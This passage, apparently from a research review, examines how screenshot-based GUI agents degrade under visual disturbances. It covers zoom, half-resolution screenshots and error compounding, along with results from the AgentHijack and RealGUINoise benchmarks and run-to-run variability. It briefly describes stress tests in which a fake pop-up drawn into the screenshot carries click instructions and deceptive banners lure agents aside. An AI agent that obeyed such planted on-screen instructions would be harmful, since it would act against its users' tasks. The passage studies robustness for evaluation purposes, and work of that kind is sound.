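Mintun and colleagues trained whole networks with their augmentations, while the LoRA runs adjusted a tiny part of a model that was already trained. Zoomed examples were also rare in the larger set. Of the eight versions of each page, five had new styles and only one was zoomed out. The training goal was to reproduce the digits of a coordinate, but an answer with mostly correct digits can still be hundreds of pixels off. Finally, if zoom does harm mainly by making targets smaller, more varied training pages would not make them larger, so training would have to teach the model to click more precisely.

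GTA1's results suggest that the training method matters. According to Wang and colleagues, its reinforcement learning drew on the same five datasets as their LoRA run with existing data. GTA1 gained 31 points over UI-TARS-1.5 on relational instructions at normal zoom, while the LoRA run gained nothing on average. The two differed in the amount of training and in how many weights could change, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference. Wang and colleagues claim only that this common, lightweight training method didn't solve the problem, not that training can't.

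Saxena and colleagues recommend that developers of vision-language models add resampling, elastic distortion, flips and blur during the first, largest stage of training. They did not test this, and screenshot agents would need a modified version. Mirroring a screenshot also requires mirroring the target's box and changing "left of" to "right of" in the instruction, and the model then trains on backward text that it will never encounter in use. Redrawing pages in a browser avoids this problem but takes more work.

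A fairer test of training would compare four versions of one model, trained with either supervised training or a click reward, each with and without varied pages. All four should use the same number of examples and update the same weights. The training pages could use zoom levels of 70%, 90% and 125%, and the test pages 80% and 150%, so that a model can't succeed by memorizing one setting. Testing on a dark theme absent from training would show whether any benefit extends to a different kind of change.

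## From one misread screen to a failed task

A corruption test scores one answer to one image. A screenshot agent may need ten or more actions to finish a task, and it receives a new screenshot after each one. A small loss of accuracy can grow over a task, or it can disappear because the agent notices its mistakes and corrects them.

### How errors multiply

If a task needs n clicks, each click independently hits its target with probability a, and any miss makes the task fail, then the chance of success is aⁿ. GTA1's hit rate was 92.8% at normal size and 89.2% at 70% zoom. Over ten clicks, that 3.6-point drop would lower its chance of success by 15 points, from 47% to 32%.

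Most misses don't ruin a task, though. If the agent notices each miss and gets one more independent try, a step fails only when both tries miss:

[1 − (1 − a)²]ⁿ

The chances of success are then about 95% and 89%, only six points apart.

Retries also use up actions, and most tests limit how many an agent can take. If a task needs eight hits within ten actions, the agent can miss twice and still finish, and it succeeds 97% of the time at normal size and 92% at 70% zoom. If each miss takes an extra action to undo, such as closing a wrong page, the agent can miss only once, and the success rates drop to 87% and 75%.

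### When the second try fails like the first

A theme or zoom level usually stays the same throughout a task. Whatever caused the first miss is still there when the agent tries again, so the second try is more likely to miss than an independent one would be. The table shows the chance of completing ten steps with one retry each:

| Chance that the retry misses too | Normal size | 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|
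| Same as for the first try (independent) | 95% | 89% |
| 50% | 69% | 57% |
| 90% | 51% | 36% |
| 100% | 47% | 32% |

Dependence between different steps can raise or lower the task success rate. Without retries, an agent with an average hit rate of 89.2% could miss at every step in 10.8% of tasks and complete the rest, for a success rate of 89%. If the same number of misses were spread so that every task contained at least one, no task would succeed. A dark theme that hides only the "Save" button barely changes the average hit rate, but it causes every task that ends with a click on "Save" to fail.

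In OpenApps, Ullrich and colleagues found that UI-TARS got stuck in loops nearly twice as often in the dark theme as in the default theme, which they saw as a sign of failed recovery. An agent might click just beside a button, receive a screenshot that looks the same as before, and click the same spot again. But a run that has already gone wrong tends to last longer, which leaves more time for loops, so the count alone can't show how many failures began with a loop.

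### Shrunken screenshots in complete tasks

*AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest direct test of a classic corruption in complete tasks. It ran each of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, a standard set of office, browser and system tasks on a Linux desktop, under nine disturbances. The agents worked from screenshots alone.

Four of the disturbances alter only the captured image. The test program shrinks it to half its width and height, scatters 50 red stars over it, adds a large subtitle, or draws a pop-up that covers a quarter of the screen, with instructions on where to click. Since the pop-up exists only in the image, the agent can't close it. The other five affect the computer itself: a second application opens, a random button gets clicked, all windows minimize, the network fails, or the screen locks.

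The table gives success rates in percent for the four strongest of the nine models. The other five each completed at most 8.1% of the undisturbed tasks, so their success rates had little room to fall.

| Disturbance | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | UI-TARS-72B-DPO | UI-TARS-7B-DPO | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2 | 22.4 | 16.2 | 11.0 |
| Half resolution | 11.7 | 14.3 | 10.0 | 6.4 |
| Red stars | 23.3 | 20.4 | 13.4 | 9.5 |
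| Subtitle | 22.8 | 19.3 | 15.6 | 10.3 |
| Pop-up | 10.3 | 15.5 | 13.1 | 1.9 |
| Second application | 19.3 | 18.9 | 13.9 | 5.8 |
| Accidental click | 22.5 | 14.4 | 14.0 | 7.5 |
| Minimized windows | 20.8 | 15.2 | 13.6 | 8.3 |
| Network failure | 22.0 | 19.8 | 13.3 | 7.5 |
| Locked screen | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.3 | 6.6 |

If the runs are independent, a difference between two of the higher scores has a standard error of about three points, so the effects of the stars and the subtitle are too small to distinguish from chance. Halving the resolution lowered UI-TARS-1.5's score by 12.5 points, or about half of its successes, and the other three models lost between 36% and 42% of theirs. This supports the expectation from corruption tests that lost resolution does more harm than many changes a person would find more striking. A small drop in reliability at each step could cause a loss this large. If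 each of ten steps became 7% less likely to succeed, the success rate would fall by about half (0.93¹⁰ is 0.48).

The shrunken screenshots measure 960 by 540 pixels, the smallest size Anthropic considers acceptable. UI-TARS's performance fell less in OpenApps, where Ullrich and colleagues reduced the screen to 480 by 320 pixels but the browser redrew the page with sharp letters. This fits the idea that shrinking a screenshot harms a model more than a smaller window does, but the tasks were also very different.

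A scaling error could explain part of the loss. Sun and colleagues describe how they shrink the image but not whether their program converts the model's coordinates back to the full screen. Without that step, any model that gives coordinates in pixels of the shrunken image would click in the wrong place. The researchers noticed that UI-TARS-1.5's clicks strayed from their targets at half resolution, which is consistent with either explanation. The published code should show whether the program converts the coordinates.

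AgentHijack provides direct evidence about one common corruption, shrinking, and about objects that cover part of the screen. It doesn't test blur, contrast, inverted colors, dark themes or browser zoom.

#### A single wrong click

The accidental click also shows how much one mistake reduces an agent's chance of finishing a task. At the third step, the test program clicks a random button, and the agent has to continue from wherever that leads. UI-TARS-1.5 kept 93% of its successes, so it can usually recover from a single stray click. UI-TARS-72B-DPO, a much larger but older model, kept only 65%.

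In one example, UI-TARS-1.5 was creating a file when a random click opened a menu. The agent then tried to save the file from that menu, although the file didn't exist yet. An agent's own misclicks may be harder to recover from than random ones, because they often land on something that resembles the target and so appear correct to the agent.

For UI-TARS-1.5, one wrong click did far less damage than a slightly worse image at every step. This is consistent with retries helping with isolated errors but often failing when the cause persists.

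Sun and colleagues also tried to make the agent more robust by training UI-TARS-1.5 on tasks with random visual disturbances and adding an "onlooker", a second copy of the trained model that describes what changed after each action. Success with pop-ups rose from 10.3% to 21.5%, but at half resolution it rose only from 11.7% to 12.5%. Success on undisturbed tasks also rose, to 27.8%, so the half-resolution rate was 45% of the undisturbed rate, compared with 48% before. The onlooker sees the same blurry text as the agent, so its reading is not an independent retry. The training tasks came from the benchmark, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new tasks.

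### How RealGUINoise measures success

*RealGUINoise* covers a wider range of disturbances. It reports 42 kinds in four groups: visual, temporal (such as slow loading), behavioral (such as unusual scrolling) and logical (such as misleading labels). It has 172 tasks on copies of real websites and 35 in Android applications, each in a clean and a disturbed version. Each of the seven agent frameworks had three attempts at each version, with at most ten steps per attempt.

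The main score, Pass@3, is the share of tasks that an agent completes at least once in three attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of passing is

1 − (1 − p)³

Pass@3 hides some unreliability, particularly for strong agents. If p falls from 80% to 60%, a quarter of single attempts that used to succeed now fail, but Pass@3 falls only from 99% to 94%. If p falls from 10% to 5%, Pass@3 drops by almost half.

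Pass@3 fell from 85.6% to 71.4% for Self-Operating Computer and from 31.3% to 17.9% for WebVoyager, which are relative losses of 16.6% and 42.9%. If all tasks were equally hard and all attempts independent, success per attempt would have fallen by about 28% and 46%. WebVoyager's relative loss would still be larger, but the gap between the frameworks would shrink from about 26 percentage points to 18.

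OpenManus had the smallest relative loss (13.8%) and AppAgent the largest (78.6%). AppAgent, which ran on phones, fell from 14 completed tasks to 3. Each phone task is worth almost three points. The other phone framework, Mobile-Agent-E, fell from 14 to 9, a loss that would not be significant under McNemar's test even if those five tasks were the only ones whose outcome changed.

GPT-5.5 judged every run, including runs of the six frameworks it also powered. In a pilot study, it agreed with human reviewers on 94% of decisions about whether a task was complete.

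#### The action difference rate

The second measure, the action difference rate (ADR), compares the steps an agent took in the disturbed version with its steps in the clean one:

ADR = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of steps that differ, D the number missing from the disturbed run, I the number of extra steps, and N the number of steps in the clean run. Two steps match if they start from equivalent screens, do the same thing and lead to equivalent screens.

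Suppose an agent searches a shop in four steps: it clicks the search box, types a query, submits it and opens the first result. In the disturbed version, it first clicks a banner and has to go back, then follows the same steps except that it opens the wrong result. The disturbed run has one different step, no missing steps and two extra steps, so the ADR is (1 + 0 + 2) / 4, or 0.75.

A high ADR can mean that an agent found a detour, and a low ADR can mean that it gave up early. Self-Operating Computer had the highest average ADR (1.34) and the highest Pass@3 in the disturbed tasks, while AppAgent had the lowest on both.

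When steps are limited, a detour can leave an agent too few to finish its task. In the clean version of one shopping task, the agent found a dress by typing a query, submitting it and reading the results. In the disturbed version, it clicked a deceptive banner, landed on another page and searched the page's source code for the product. It eventually returned to the search box but reached the step limit before it could give an answer.

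### What the visual disturbances add

Visual disturbances reduced Pass@3 by 16.0%, the smallest drop of the four groups. Behavioral disturbances reduced it by 23.1%, logical ones by 26.7% and temporal ones by 35.3%. But visual disturbances had the highest ADR, at 1.15, so agents often reached the goal by a different route.

| Framework | What the model receives | Loss in Pass@3, visual | ADR, visual |
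|---|---|---|---|
| OpenManus | Text from its tools, no image | 6.2% | 1.10 |
| Claude Computer Use | Screenshot | 6.6% | 0.67 |
| Self-Operating Computer | Screenshot | 10.1% | 1.33 |
| Mobile-Agent-E | Screenshot, recognized text and icons | 12.5% | 1.69 |
| WebVoyager | Marked screenshot, text of the elements | 20.0% | 1.07 |
| Browser-Use | Screenshot, page structure | 41.4% | 1.06 |
| AppAgent | Labeled screenshot, list of elements | 62.5% | 0.70 |

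OpenManus lost 6.2% even though it receives no screenshots, so its loss can't come from misread pixels. The two frameworks that rely on screenshots alone did not lose much more. The frameworks that lost the most combine an image with a list of elements or the page structure. These results do not necessarily contradict the idea that the accessibility tree protects an agent from visual changes, because RealGUINoise alters the page or the application itself, and a banner or an embedded window can change the list of elements too. The frameworks also differ in many other ways.

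The visual group is a poor match for corruption research because it includes cookie banners, videos and tiny close buttons. One of its members, a web page embedded inside another, caused a loss of 100%. Only a few of the disturbances resemble the changes in corruption tests:

- On websites, these include inverted and dimmed colors, a blurred gray page, pale text and small text.
- On phones, they are a dark translucent layer over the application and "font scale", which shrinks both text and controls.

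The only one of these disturbances singled out in the written results is blurring the page and removing its color, which caused almost no loss. This is consistent with the small losses from blur in GUI grounding. But the 172 web tasks are spread over more than 30 kinds of disturbance, so each kind has only about five tasks, and the paper doesn't state how strong the blur was.

RealGUINoise's written results don't give a separate figure for font scale, and there are too few phone tasks for a precise one. The visual losses of 12.5% and 62.5% fit one and five failures out of eight tasks that the two phone frameworks completed in the clean version. Those eight tasks are spread over four kinds of visual disturbance, so only about two involve font scale. RealGUINoise therefore can't show whether the modest losses from zooming out in GUI grounding become large losses over a whole task.

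The ADR also lacks a baseline. It averaged 0.81 even when an agent succeeded in both versions. The paper attributes this to the disturbances but reports no comparison between two clean runs, which can themselves differ considerably.

### How much identical runs differ

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, repeated OSWorld tasks without changing anything. GPT-5, running in the Agent S3 framework, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten, so the outcome varied between runs for about 42% of the tasks.

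The same figures show that assuming independence can be misleading. In a separate set of three runs per task, GPT-5 succeeded in 57.6% of attempts. If every task had this chance of success and the runs were independent, the agent would solve almost every task at least once in ten runs and almost none ten times in a row. But the agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others, so extra attempts help less than they would under those assumptions.

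The table shows results from three runs per task. A task with one or two successes gives different outcomes in two of the three possible pairs of runs. The last column gives the resulting range for the flip rate between two identical runs.

| Model | Average success | Solved in all three runs | Flip rate between identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 9–18% |
| GPT-5 with Agent S3 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 12–24% |
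| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 15–30% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3% | 15.2% | 10–20% |

Removing the randomness from a model's choice of words doesn't make its results consistent across runs. For UI-TARS-1.5, it raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs from 15.2% to 20.5%, but average success was 29.0%, so some tasks still succeeded only sometimes. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the share solved in all three runs fell from 22.2% to 16.6%. The remaining variation may come from the computer, for example from windows that open at different speeds.

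Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tested cosmetic changes that did not affect how the tasks worked. They compared three ordinary runs with one ordinary run plus two in altered environments. Claude's average success fell from 70.2% to 67.5%, but the share of tasks it solved in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%, a significant drop. GPT-5's 3.8-point drop on this stricter measure was not significant, and Kimi's result barely changed. A person whose computer switches to a dark theme every evening needs the agent to work in both themes, so the stricter measure better reflects their experience.

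#### What a claim about themes needs

Only flips beyond the rate between identical runs, or a clear excess of new failures over new successes, are evidence that a theme matters.

The number of tasks determines how small an effect a test can detect. Suppose each task is run once in each theme and 15% of the outcomes flip. With all 369 OSWorld tasks, that is about 55 flips, and McNemar's test becomes significant when new failures outnumber new successes by 17, a 4.6-point drop in success rate. With 100 tasks, the drop has to reach about 9 points. More repetitions can't replace more tasks. If only one task uses a control that the dark theme hides, a hundred repetitions will give a precise failure rate for that task but very little information about how common such controls are.
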